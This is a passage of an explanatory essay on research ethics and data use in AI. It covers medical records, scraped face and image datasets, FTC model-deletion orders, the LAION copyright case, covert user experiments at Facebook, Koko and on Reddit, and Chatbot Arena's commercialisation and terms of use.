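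The ICO has apparently finished with the complaints, but its reasoning is hard to examine. According to medConfidential, the ICO decided that NHS England was the controller and HDR UK was not, and accepted that Foresight was Covid research because NHS England had accepted it. medConfidential also says the ICO found that the project had not followed NHS England's own rules. This summary needs some caution, because medConfidential is a party to the dispute and openly hostile to HDR UK, and the official record offers little to check it against. The ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight in September 2025, according to *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in its log of information requests. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) adds that the investigation report seems not to be public either.

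If that summary is accurate, the ICO settled the hardest question by deferring to the organization under investigation. medConfidential argues that HDR UK was really in charge, citing the Foresight researchers' August 2026 preprint, which lists an HDR UK email address for data access requests. The address is weak evidence of legal control, but the approval board is better evidence because it was deciding who could use the records and for what.

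The researchers say in the preprint they had tested the model's predictions but had not asked to export any results before the pause. The public therefore still has no checked figures on how well Foresight works, although NHS England says in its case study that the model "demonstrates significant potential benefits". medConfidential says nobody has submitted the project for approval under the normal process.

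The rules have since become more favourable to the researchers. In 2026 the government issued a new direction that allows uses of the pandemic GP data beyond Covid. A similar project might now be lawful from the start, but the direction came years after the training and cannot retroactively authorise it, so it does not resolve the earlier doubt about permission. Ministers also propose to take control of patient records away from GP practices, which would remove the legal standing behind the doctors' objection.

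## Academic image datasets: faces and LAION

GPs could object to Foresight because they had supplied records on a stated condition. Academic image datasets also come with conditions, usually a ban on commercial use. But the researchers who gathered the images wrote those conditions, and many of the people pictured did not know the datasets existed.

### Faces collected as benchmarks

Face recognition researchers compare their methods on shared test collections called benchmarks. Early benchmarks mostly contained photographs taken in laboratories. From 2007, researchers increasingly collected photographs of faces from the web, so they did not have to recruit people to pose.

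The University of Washington built one such benchmark, MegaFace, from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Flickr encouraged its users to attach Creative Commons licenses, which let strangers reuse a photograph on conditions the photographer chooses. In 2014 Yahoo, Flickr's owner, and several partners released 99.2 million of these photographs for research. The Washington team took 3.3 million of them and extracted 4.75 million faces. Adam Harvey, a Berlin researcher who traces how such datasets spread, reported in *MegaFace Dataset* (Harvey, 2021) that 69 percent of the photographs had licenses prohibiting commercial use. All of the licenses required credit, which the dataset did not give. The licenses let photographers set conditions on reuse but gave no such control to other people in the pictures, such as wedding guests.

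To download MegaFace, a researcher had to agree to use it "only for non-commercial research and educational purposes". The University of Washington let company employees sign up if their employer accepted the same terms. The motive given in the paper introducing MegaFace was to help developers decide which algorithm is "better to implement or buy", so the research was tied to sales from the start. Companies ran their algorithms on the benchmark and advertised the scores. Citing *The New York Times*, Harvey lists the defense contractor Northrop Grumman, TikTok's owner ByteDance and the Chinese surveillance company Megvii among those that downloaded it. A download does not prove that a company used the faces in a product, but outsiders have almost no way to find out.

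Microsoft Research published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016, with about 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people. It had collected them from the web without asking anyone. In *Microsoft Celeb* (2021), Harvey found that the supposed celebrities included journalists, academics and artists. Microsoft also supplied 900,000 names without pictures, so other researchers could search for the faces themselves. The dataset's terms allowed only non-commercial research. The *Financial Times* used citations in AI papers to identify IBM, Panasonic, Alibaba, Nvidia, Hitachi, SenseTime and Megvii as users (reprinted in The Irish Times as *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*).

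The DukeMTMC dataset had gone through an ethics committee. In 2014, eight cameras filmed about 2,000 people, mostly students walking between classes at Duke University, for research on tracking people from one camera to the next. The researchers put up posters with a contact for anyone who wanted their data erased, but nobody wrote to them. *You asked about the Duke data set study* (The Duke Chronicle, 2019) notes that Carlo Tomasi, one of the researchers, did not mention consent forms. In a letter of apology, *Video analysis research at Duke* (The Duke Chronicle, 2019), Tomasi admitted departing from the committee's guidance by filming outdoors and by "making the data available without protections". Tomasi did not blame the committee, which the team had failed to consult at critical points.

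Tomasi also wrote that the team studied motion and had no interest in identifying anyone. Other researchers later used the footage to build a dataset for recognizing faces in low-resolution video. Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021) lists papers from SenseTime, Megvii, Microsoft, IBM and China's National University of Defense Technology that used the original dataset or datasets derived from it.

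After the *Financial Times* reported on these uses in April 2019, Microsoft and the Duke team took their datasets offline. Microsoft said it took its dataset down "because the research challenge is over". Harvey told the *Financial Times*, "You can't make a data set disappear." By June 10, people had downloaded MS-Celeb-1M 44 times from a file-sharing site. That October the organizers of a face recognition contest offered entrants a 25-gigabyte package of faces from the dataset, and in November Microsoft's own researchers published a paper that used it.

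### How much the withdrawals achieved

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied how researchers had used three image datasets. From a list of 54 datasets of faces and people, they chose the two most cited datasets that had been taken down, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, and the most cited overall, Labeled Faces in the Wild. They also looked for derivatives, meaning altered or relabeled copies and models trained on the images. They used a scholarly search engine to find papers that cited the datasets or their derivatives, and read a sample of 946 to see which had used the data.

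In a sample of one-fifth of the papers collected for each dataset, those published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals, used DukeMTMC or a derivative 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or a derivative 54 times. The full totals were probably about 365 and 270. Only one of the 73 DukeMTMC uses and 11 of the 54 MS-Celeb-1M uses involved the original dataset. Of the other MS-Celeb-1M uses, 17 involved derived datasets and 26 involved models already trained on the faces and posted online for others to build on.

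Some of the 2020 papers may have been under way or under review when the originals were withdrawn, so these figures do not show how many researchers ignored a withdrawal. Peng and colleagues point out that neither withdrawal came with a request to stop using the data. The creators of another dataset, Tiny Images, did ask people to delete their copies.

The pre-trained models matter most for commercialization. Peng and colleagues found 21 code repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Three kept the non-commercial restriction, nine had licenses that permit commercial use, and nine had no license. They also read online discussions where developers asked whether they could sell such models. One person replied that nearly everyone assumes a dataset's license does not apply to models trained on it, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did".

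The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, and their study barely examined use outside published papers. But there is a legal gap. A company that trained a model on non-commercial data in order to sell it would fairly clearly break the license, while one that downloaded a model a university had trained on the same data would get much the same benefit and might not break any rules. Peng and colleagues recommend that licenses state whether they cover trained models. UK Biobank's rules do. They show that a dataset's owner can impose limits on models if it knows who has the data, but nobody knows who has all the copies of MS-Celeb-1M.

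### Orders to delete models

A regulator can go further than a dataset's creator and order a company to destroy models trained on wrongly obtained data. This remedy is called model deletion, or algorithmic disgorgement, and its best-known American example also involved faces.

Everalbum, a California company, ran a photo storage app called Ever. In January 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, announced a settlement over charges that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had extracted faces from users' photos, combined them with faces from public datasets and trained recognition software that it offered to businesses. The order required it to delete three things:

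- the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts;
- face embeddings made from users' photos without their express consent;
- any face recognition models or algorithms developed with users' photos or videos.

The last item was the most important. The World Privacy Forum quotes Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, who wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He complained that the commission had previously let companies keep algorithms that got much of their value from improperly obtained data. The UK regulator's remedy for Streams had likewise left a working product in place.

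The FTC used the remedy again in 2022, when WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete photos from its face recognition system and any algorithms developed with them, after the system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

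A more recent settlement was weaker. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company, without telling the users. On March 30, 2026, the FTC settled with OkCupid and its parent, Match Group. HaystackID describes a 20-year order that prohibits the companies from misrepresenting how they handle data but imposes no financial penalty. The order did not require Clarifai to delete anything, according to Riverfront Times' *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech*. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified in April that it had deleted the photos. It also told Representative Lori Trahan that it had deleted any models trained on them, which may by then have been in use for more than a decade. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reports that Trahan called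 this a step in the right direction but said the FTC should never have settled for less.

These orders would be hard to extend to academic datasets because the FTC's case against Everalbum depended on what the company had told its own customers. The people pictured in MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M had received no promises from the researchers who built the datasets, and had no dealings with companies that downloaded their faces. Everalbum's use of public datasets gave the FTC no comparable ground for an order.

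### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion

LAION, a German nonprofit, built the much larger LAION-5B dataset so that anyone could train on it. The Japan Times (2023) describes a small team of volunteers working with Christoph Schuhmann, a high school physics and computer science teacher. The work cost roughly $10,000, according to *LAION Roars*, and was meant to keep large technology companies from being the only ones with training data on this scale.

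The volunteers started from an American dataset of web addresses of images and the text that accompanied them. In 2021 they downloaded each image, used software to check whether the text described it, and discarded the pair if the match was too poor. For the remaining 5.85 billion image-text pairs, they kept the address and the text but not the image. LAION offers this dataset free of charge, but anyone who wants to train on the pictures has to download them from the original sites.

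Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions, was the most famous model trained on the dataset. Academic researchers in Munich developed its underlying method. Stability AI, a London company, donated computing power to train the model on part of LAION-5B, and 404 Media reports that the company also funded development. The model's weights became freely available in August 2022. Stability AI sold access through its DreamStudio service and, within two months of the release, had raised about $100 million at a valuation of around $1 billion.

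#### The "data laundering" argument

In *AI Data Laundering* (2022), the technology writer Andy Baio called this route "a kind of data laundering" because the research stage separates the finished product from the people whose work went into it. A company that scraped billions of pictures for a commercial product would risk lawsuits from photographers and artists. But if a nonprofit collects the data and a university trains the model, a court may excuse the copying as research. The nonprofit or university then publishes the result under a license that permits commercial use, and the company that paid for the computing builds a product on it.

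Defenders of LAION can point out that outsiders can inspect an open dataset but not a company's private one. Kneschke, a German photographer, was able to discover that his pictures were in LAION's. In December 2023 Stanford researchers reported more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse among the linked material, according to Fortune (2023). LAION took the dataset down and published a cleaned version the following year. The laundering metaphor is also a little unfair, since money launderers hide where their money came from, while LAION published its list of sources and Stability AI's support was public.

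This is a good defense of publishing datasets, but it does not address Baio's complaint about who is responsible for the product. The Stanford findings came more than a year after Stable Diffusion's release, and cleaning the dataset did not change the copies of the model that people had already downloaded. Kneschke could find his photographs, but when he asked LAION to remove them, it replied that it had only links, according to TechnoLlama. The dataset's openness helped him discover the use, but he had to sue to find out whether it was lawful.

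### Europe's two copyright exceptions

A project classed as research is more likely to need ethics review under the Common Rule, but copyright law lets it use works without asking permission, so a dataset's makers have good reason to want their project classed that way.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to extract information such as patterns. Without these exceptions, copying a photograph for analysis would normally need the copyright holder's permission, even if no person looked at the copy.

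Article 3 covers research organizations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research. Copyright holders cannot opt out of it. Article 4 covers mining by anyone, including companies, for any purpose. Copyright holders can opt out of Article 4, but for works online they must do so in machine-readable form. Both articles require lawful access to the works. Germany implements Article 3 in section 60d of its Copyright Act and Article 4 in section 44b.

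The drafters foresaw something like data laundering. An organization cannot use the research exception if a company has decisive influence over the organization and preferential access to its results.

### *Kneschke v. LAION*

In 2021 LAION downloaded a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued in Hamburg to stop LAION from copying the picture, and LAION did not dispute that it had made a copy.

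In September 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim against LAION under the research exception. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) reports that many observers had expected it to decide the case under the general exception. According to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright*, the judges leaned toward accepting the agency's plain-language ban as a valid opt-out. A company relying on the general exception might therefore have lost the same case.

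Kneschke appealed, and the Hamburg Higher Regional Court ruled against him in December 2025 under both exceptions. A press release from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, reproduced in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), summarizes the Hamburg court's reasoning. On the general exception, the appeal judges held that checking whether a picture matches its caption is itself data mining. The agency's ban did not count, because Kneschke had not shown that machines in 2021 could read a reservation written in ordinary language.

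They held that building the dataset counted as applied research for the purposes of the research exception, because it was a methodical, verifiable process aimed at future knowledge. Commercial developers can use the dataset too, but that is because LAION published it for everyone. Grünecker adds that these developers had no decisive influence on LAION.

Later commercial use did not make the dataset's creation commercial, because the court judged the copying by LAION's own purpose and independence. This seems right. If any later sale could undo a research exception, a university could never safely publish a dataset, since it cannot control what every reader does with it. But the test for company influence is narrow. A company could pay for a nonprofit's computing and be the best placed to profit from the result without controlling the nonprofit or getting the data first.

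The ruling also did not extend LAION's research exception to Stability AI or anyone else. The appeal court said it did not matter for this case whether training a generative model counts as data mining. Because LAION distributes links, a company that trains on the dataset has to copy the pictures itself and needs its own legal basis for doing so. A commercial developer would normally rely on the general exception, so a photographer's machine-readable opt-out would bind it, though it would not have stopped LAION. This closes part of the route that Baio described, but it does not cover a model that a university has already trained, because a company can download the weights without copying any photographs.

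The Federal Court of Justice heard the case on September 3, 2026. Preiss reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) that the judges were poised to send questions to the EU's Court of Justice. They are due to announce their decision on December 17, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

The EU court already has a related case, in which a Hungarian publisher is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, wrote in an opinion that the general exception usually covers AI training, provided that developers avoid obviously illegal sources. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) notes that the court often follows such opinions but does not have to. Szpunar also considered the questions about training inadmissible, partly because nothing showed that Gemini had trained on the publisher's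 articles, so the judges may not answer them. If they do, and agree that the exception usually covers training, European companies will have less need for a nonprofit intermediary, except when copyright holders have opted out.

### The same chain under American law

The US has no separate copyright exception for data mining. Its courts apply fair use, which weighs the purpose of the copying (including whether it is commercial), the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. The statute lists research among its example purposes, but a research purpose does not guarantee a finding of fair use.

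In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the US Supreme Court stressed that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and not for another. Under that reasoning, a court could excuse the nonprofit LAION's copying of pictures to build a dataset and still reject a company's copying of the same pictures for a commercial image generator.

The US Copyright Office took a similar view in its May 2025 pre-publication report on generative AI training, which does not bind judges. The Office placed uses on a spectrum. At one end, noncommercial research that does not let a model reproduce parts of the works is likely to be fair. At the other, copying from pirate sources to generate competing content is unlikely to be fair when licenses are reasonably available. A dataset like LAION-5B can be used for purposes at both ends, so a research purpose alone would count for less in an American court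 than it did in Hamburg.

Copyright claims over finished models are difficult in any country. A photographer who sues a company that did not train the model may have to show that the weights themselves contain a copy of the picture. In November 2025 an English judge rejected that argument about Stable Diffusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. A week later a Munich court accepted a version of it in a case against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models could reproduce.

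## Experiments on users at Facebook, Koko and Reddit

LAION won its case in Hamburg partly because the judges counted the making of its dataset as research. A company that tests something on its own users has more reason not to call it research. In the US, private studies without federal money seldom need ethics review, and a test that nobody calls research attracts little notice. Facebook and the peer-support service Koko each ran tests without an outside ethics committee, and criticism began only after they described the results in public. University of Zurich researchers consulted an ethics committee before they tested AI on Reddit users, but its advice was not binding.

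### Facebook's News Feed

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread between friends online. Adam Kramer, a Facebook researcher, published the results in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who were both at Cornell University at the time of the experiment. Their paper was *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014).

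Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. In one experiment, each time a user loaded the feed, Facebook left out each positive post with a probability between 10 and 90 percent, depending on the user. The other experiment did the same with negative posts. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own writing.

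People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every 1,000, and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The largest effects had a Cohen's d of 0.02, meaning the groups' averages differed by a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Few users could have noticed a change that small, but an average over so many people can hide a few who reacted badly. The only condition for inclusion that the paper mentions is that users viewed Facebook in English.

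Facebook didn't ask any of the users in the experiment for permission. The paper treats their acceptance of the company's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts as informed consent.

Cornell's ethics committee concluded that it had nothing to review. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), a blog post that collects the competing accounts, quotes the university's explanation that Hancock was "not directly engaged in human research" because Facebook had run the experiment independently and he had seen only results, never users' data. This explanation splits the project into a company's intervention, which no rule covered, and an academic analysis, which involved no human subjects. That split is doubtful because the paper credits all three authors with designing the research, though Cornell described its researchers' early role as "initial discussions".

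The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) required both ethics approval and informed consent. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, had understood from the authors that Cornell's committee approved the work as a "pre-existing dataset", and thought the journal should not second-guess that decision. A month after publication, the journal's editor-in-chief wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule and that the rule did not stop academics from using Facebook's data. Verma still found it "a matter of concern" that the company might not have fully respected the principles of consent and opting out. The journal did not retract the paper.

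Ethics committees have continued to accept this division of labor. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads* compared Covid-19 vaccination ads in six countries through Meta's testing system, and the researchers saw only totals. The University of Texas at Austin's committee ruled the study exempt, and the researchers did not seek consent. The ads look harmless, but the same reasoning would apply to a much riskier test, because it depends on who handled the data, not on what happened to the users.

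### Koko's AI-assisted replies

Koko lets people in distress exchange short anonymous messages with other users on apps such as Discord. In October 2022 it offered the helpers replies drafted by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which they could edit, send or reject. About 4,000 people received some 30,000 of these messages. On January 6, 2023, Koko's co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that recipients had rated them higher than ones written by humans alone and that response times had halved. But Morris wrote that the replies lost their appeal once "people learned the messages were co-created by a machine", and that Koko had therefore withdrawn the feature.

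Many readers concluded that Koko had kept the AI secret. In Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), Morris said users had known from the start, because each message carried a note saying it was written in collaboration with the bot. In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, he said the "people" in the tweet were himself and his team. NBC News's *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023) reported that the note gave no details of what the bot had done, and that users could opt out only by not reading the reply. Koko's introduction on Discord promised "real people who truly get you". Someone in distress could easily have seen the note and still thought a person had written the message.

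No ethics committee reviewed the test. *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, by Edwards, reports Morris's view that it "would be exempt" from consent requirements because he did not plan to publish. Morris was wrong about the Common Rule, under which publication makes no difference, but Koko needed no exemption because it had no federal funding. Edwards first wrote that research without consent was illegal unless a committee waived the consent requirement, and later had to correct the article. Gizmodo made a similar correction. After the criticism, Morris said Koko was looking into outside review of product changes.

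Koko had also run a more formal experiment with a psychologist at Stony Brook University in August and September 2022. Koko gave young social media users whose posts suggested a risk of self-harm either a crisis hotline number or a short online exercise. Stony Brook's committee decided that this was not human subjects research, because Koko had recruited the 374 participants and the university team only analyzed data without names. Cornell had used much the same reasoning for Facebook's News Feed experiment, but Koko's participants were people who might be suicidal.

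### The Zurich bots on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, Zurich researchers secretly answered 1,061 posts with AI-written comments. Their abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three randomly assigned versions:

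- A generic version saw only the post.
- A personalized version also received the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from up to 100 earlier posts and comments.
- A third version came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas in the past.

For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, had a model choose one in a knockout tournament, and posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes. The personalized comments won deltas 18 percent of the time, the generic ones 17 percent and the third version 9 percent, compared with 3 percent for human comments. These figures exclude more than half of the posts, which were later deleted. They also don't separate the effect of good arguments from that of invented experience. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for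 ethics concerns* (2025), the forum's moderators found accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

According to the abstract, the university's ethics committee approved the study. But according to the university, the researchers submitted it in April 2024 as one of four studies, and the committee called it "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised them to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, Swissinfo reports. The researchers told participants nothing during the test and knowingly broke the forum's ban on AI comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's decisions were "not legally binding".

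The moderators made the experiment public on April 26, 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, calling the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers then decided not to publish. The committee now plans stricter reviews and will consult online communities before experiments, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

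OpenAI had also measured how persuasive its models were using the same forum, but with a downloaded copy of old discussions. The moderators treated that difference as the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable research. Members had not individually agreed to OpenAI's use either, but OpenAI had not lied to them to get a reaction.

### Meyer's "A/B" argument

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, was among the Facebook study's defenders in 2014, according to Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm*. She points out that organizations impose untested policies on people all the time. She argues that if a company may give everyone version A or give everyone version B, then giving each version to half of them exposes nobody to anything unacceptable and shows which version is better. Yet people often object to the comparison even when they would have accepted either version for everybody.

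Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) looked for this pattern in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wants to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety steps. Printing the steps on doctors' badges scored 3.93 on average, and putting them on posters scored 4.35. Assigning patients at random to one or the other, to see which worked better, scored 2.74.

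The researchers found the same thing in six of seven further scenarios, including genetic testing and driverless cars, though the average effect was less than half as large. The exception was basic income. Health care workers objected about as strongly as the public did. In the four experiments where the researchers analyzed written comments, 18 percent of those who read about a comparison complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a single policy made this complaint, although nobody had asked for consent in that case either.

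In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) gave a simpler explanation, that people may object to an experiment because they object to one of the policies it tests. Suppose 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and a different 30 percent can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each objectionable to 30 percent, but an experiment that hands out both at random is objectionable to 60 percent, even if none of them dislike experiments. Since each of Meyer's participants had rated only one option, Dietvorst and colleagues paired up ratings to estimate each person's less favored policy. In the seven further scenarios, that policy's average rating was 3.44 and the experiment's was 3.48, so the aversion disappeared. They did not re-analyze the hospital scenario or one about blood pressure drugs, where they thought the descriptions made the experimenter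 look worse.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) addressed this by having the same people rate all the options. They still found aversion to experiments in five studies, reported in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*. In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mažar (2023) and two colleagues repeated one original study and tested six altered versions. The exact repeat showed the aversion, but they concluded from the altered versions that it was neither robust nor general. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the altered versions changed too many things at once to explain why the effect had faded, and that it still appeared on some measures.

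Some people do object to an experiment comparing two policies they accept, at least in certain scenarios, but Meyer's first studies probably overstated how much. That objection also explains little of the anger over Reddit. Hardly anyone would accept a policy of having fake accounts pose as rape survivors to argue with everyone on a forum, so the experiment fails Meyer's condition that both versions be unobjectionable. Dietvorst and colleagues say much the same about Facebook, and they may be right, since users would surely have disliked a feed that hid their friends' good news from everyone. Koko fits Meyer's argument better. If it had added AI drafts as a permanent feature, with the same vague note, critics might have had no experiment to condemn.

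### Learning less, or publishing less

If review and consent apply only to research, a company can avoid them by launching changes without testing them, so the rules would favor the more dangerous choice. Suppose a company has 10 million users and is considering a change that might upset some of them. Testing it on 1 percent exposes 100,000 people and may reveal the harm. Launching it for everyone exposes all 10 million, and without a comparison group the company may never discover the harm.

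American law seldom restricts the tests themselves, so for now companies have more reason to avoid publishing than to avoid testing. Facebook's experiment caused an outcry only when the paper appeared, more than two years later. Morris, who said that he had been trying to be transparent, told Gizmodo, "I shouldn't have tried discussing it on Twitter". In the same article, the psychiatrist John Torous complained that companies' failed mental health experiments tend to go unpublished, so others can't learn from them. Meyer and colleagues warned that policymakers who expect objections may drop their tests or run them in secret. These incentives are plausible and there are a few examples, but nobody has shown how many tests companies abandon or hide for this reason.

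### Whether research subjects are owed more

There is still a serious case for stricter rules. A doctor is supposed to choose the treatment that is best for the patient. In an experiment, the study design determines what each participant gets, and its purpose is to answer a question, so participants bear a risk for other people's benefit. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* relates this to Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, which researchers risk breaking when they don't ask for consent. The Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst argues more practically in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people who take part in a study are providing a service, so they have to be told about the risks even when they are low.

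This explains why research deserves more scrutiny than good medical care. It is a much weaker reason to scrutinize research more than ordinary business, because a company that rearranges a feed to keep people scrolling is not acting for their benefit either. Kramer and colleagues describe their experiment as one of the tests Facebook continually runs to make the feed more relevant and engaging. If the duty comes from using people for someone else's purposes, it also applies when a company launches a change without testing it.

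The aim of an experiment still matters when it leads researchers to do things they otherwise wouldn't. The Zurich team invented identities and profiled strangers only because the study called for it, and an ethics committee should be able to stop that. For milder comparisons, a summary of a talk by Meyer on Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking them to help find out. A covert test of persuasion can't begin that way, but the Zurich team could have asked the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help when researchers approached them first.

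## Volunteers who test models: Chatbot Arena and red-teaming

Unlike the people in the Facebook and Reddit experiments, who did not know they were part of an experiment, people who vote on Chatbot Arena or take part in red-teaming know that they are testing AI. Chatbot Arena is a public website for comparing language models. Red-teamers deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm so that its developers can find the faults. People in both groups may not know who will profit from the results, and often neither the rules for research subjects nor the rules for employees cover them.

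### From a Berkeley project to a company

LMSYS, a research group with members at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models that the site chooses. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can then vote for either answer, call a tie or reject both, and learns which models wrote the answers only after voting.

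The votes met a need because the public keeps supplying new test questions. Companies train models on so much of the internet that a fixed set of questions is likely to end up in the training data. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 240,000 votes and found that ordinary visitors agreed well with expert raters. By May 2025 the site, renamed LMArena, had over 3 million votes on more than 400 models.

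LMSYS (2024) described the site as an open-source project funded by gifts of money and computing credits with "no strings attached". In May 2025 the founders' new company raised $100 million at a $600 million valuation, according to Bort (2026), in *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*. It raised another $150 million in January 2026, at a $1.7 billion valuation. The University of California's own investment arm was one of the two lead investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Another investor, Andreessen Horowitz, had earlier sponsored the research project.

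The company, now called Arena, sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that this service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

Chatbot Arena has never paid its voters, but it gives them free access to models that would otherwise cost money, sometimes before their release. That is a better deal than Memorial Sloan Kettering's patients got for their slides.

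### How votes become a ranking

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. In its launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the group used the Elo system from chess, and it later moved to a related method called the Bradley-Terry model. This gives every model a strength, a positive number. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

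Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C, with no ties. A's strength must be 1.5 times B's, because 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) is 0.6, and B's must be 1.5 times C's. A is therefore 2.25 times as strong as C, and the formula predicts that A would win 69 percent of votes against C, though no voter has compared the two. On the chess scale, a tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points, so a 1.5-fold difference equals about 70. If B has 1,000 points, A has 1,070 and C has 930.

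Now suppose voters also compare A and C, and each wins 50 of 100 votes. No set of strengths fits all three results exactly, so the ranking program uses the strengths that make the three results together most probable. A falls to about 1,023 points and C rises to about 977. A's lead over B shrinks from 70 points to 23, even though no one has cast a new vote between A and B.

Each vote can change the scores of models that were not in the matchup, so the ranking depends on how the site picks matchups and which results it counts, neither of which voters see.

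### What voters agreed to, then and now

The early terms were only a few lines long. LMSYS's *gradio web server*, a copy of the site's code that seems to date from early 2024, includes a notice describing the service as a research preview. In the notice, LMSYS reserved the right to distribute users' conversations under a Creative Commons Attribution license or a similar one. Such a license lets anyone reuse the text, even commercially, if they give credit.

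LMSYS used that right to publish 33,000 conversations with votes in July 2023 and, later, one million conversations from about 210,000 users, which *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) describes. The researchers treated acceptance of the terms of use as consent. They also knew that the data had commercial value. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) cites an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on human preference data for one of its models, and it lists training better models among the hoped-for uses.

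In 2024 LMSYS said it would periodically publish 20 percent of its vote data, including prompts and answers, and hold back the rest so that developers could not train on it. A developer could ask for early access to data about its own models, but only to data that LMSYS would later publish.

Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement*, dated February 2026, users own what they write but give the company a permanent, irrevocable license to use it and "derive revenue or other remuneration" from it. Arena can transfer or sublicense this right. The companies whose models appear on the site may also use the content to improve their own products. Users may not sell the models' answers. Disputes go to individual arbitration, with no class actions, unless a user opts out within 30 days. LMArena's terms already had the same license wording in September 2025, around the time it launched its paid service.

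Under Arena's *Privacy Policy*, in force since December 2025, the company may give prompts, votes and "other personal information" to model developers for use in their products, and it does not necessarily control what they do with them. It may also publish data that includes personal information. In its *FAQ*, however, Arena promises that anything it shares publicly or with developers is de-identified. An older FAQ from LMArena went further: "We never share any personal information, just the conversation and votes." These statements may all describe the company's practice accurately, because a privacy policy usually permits more than a company does. But a curious voter would probably read the FAQ rather than the policy, which is what a lawyer would rely on. Removing a name also does little to protect someone who has pasted a medical history into the prompt.

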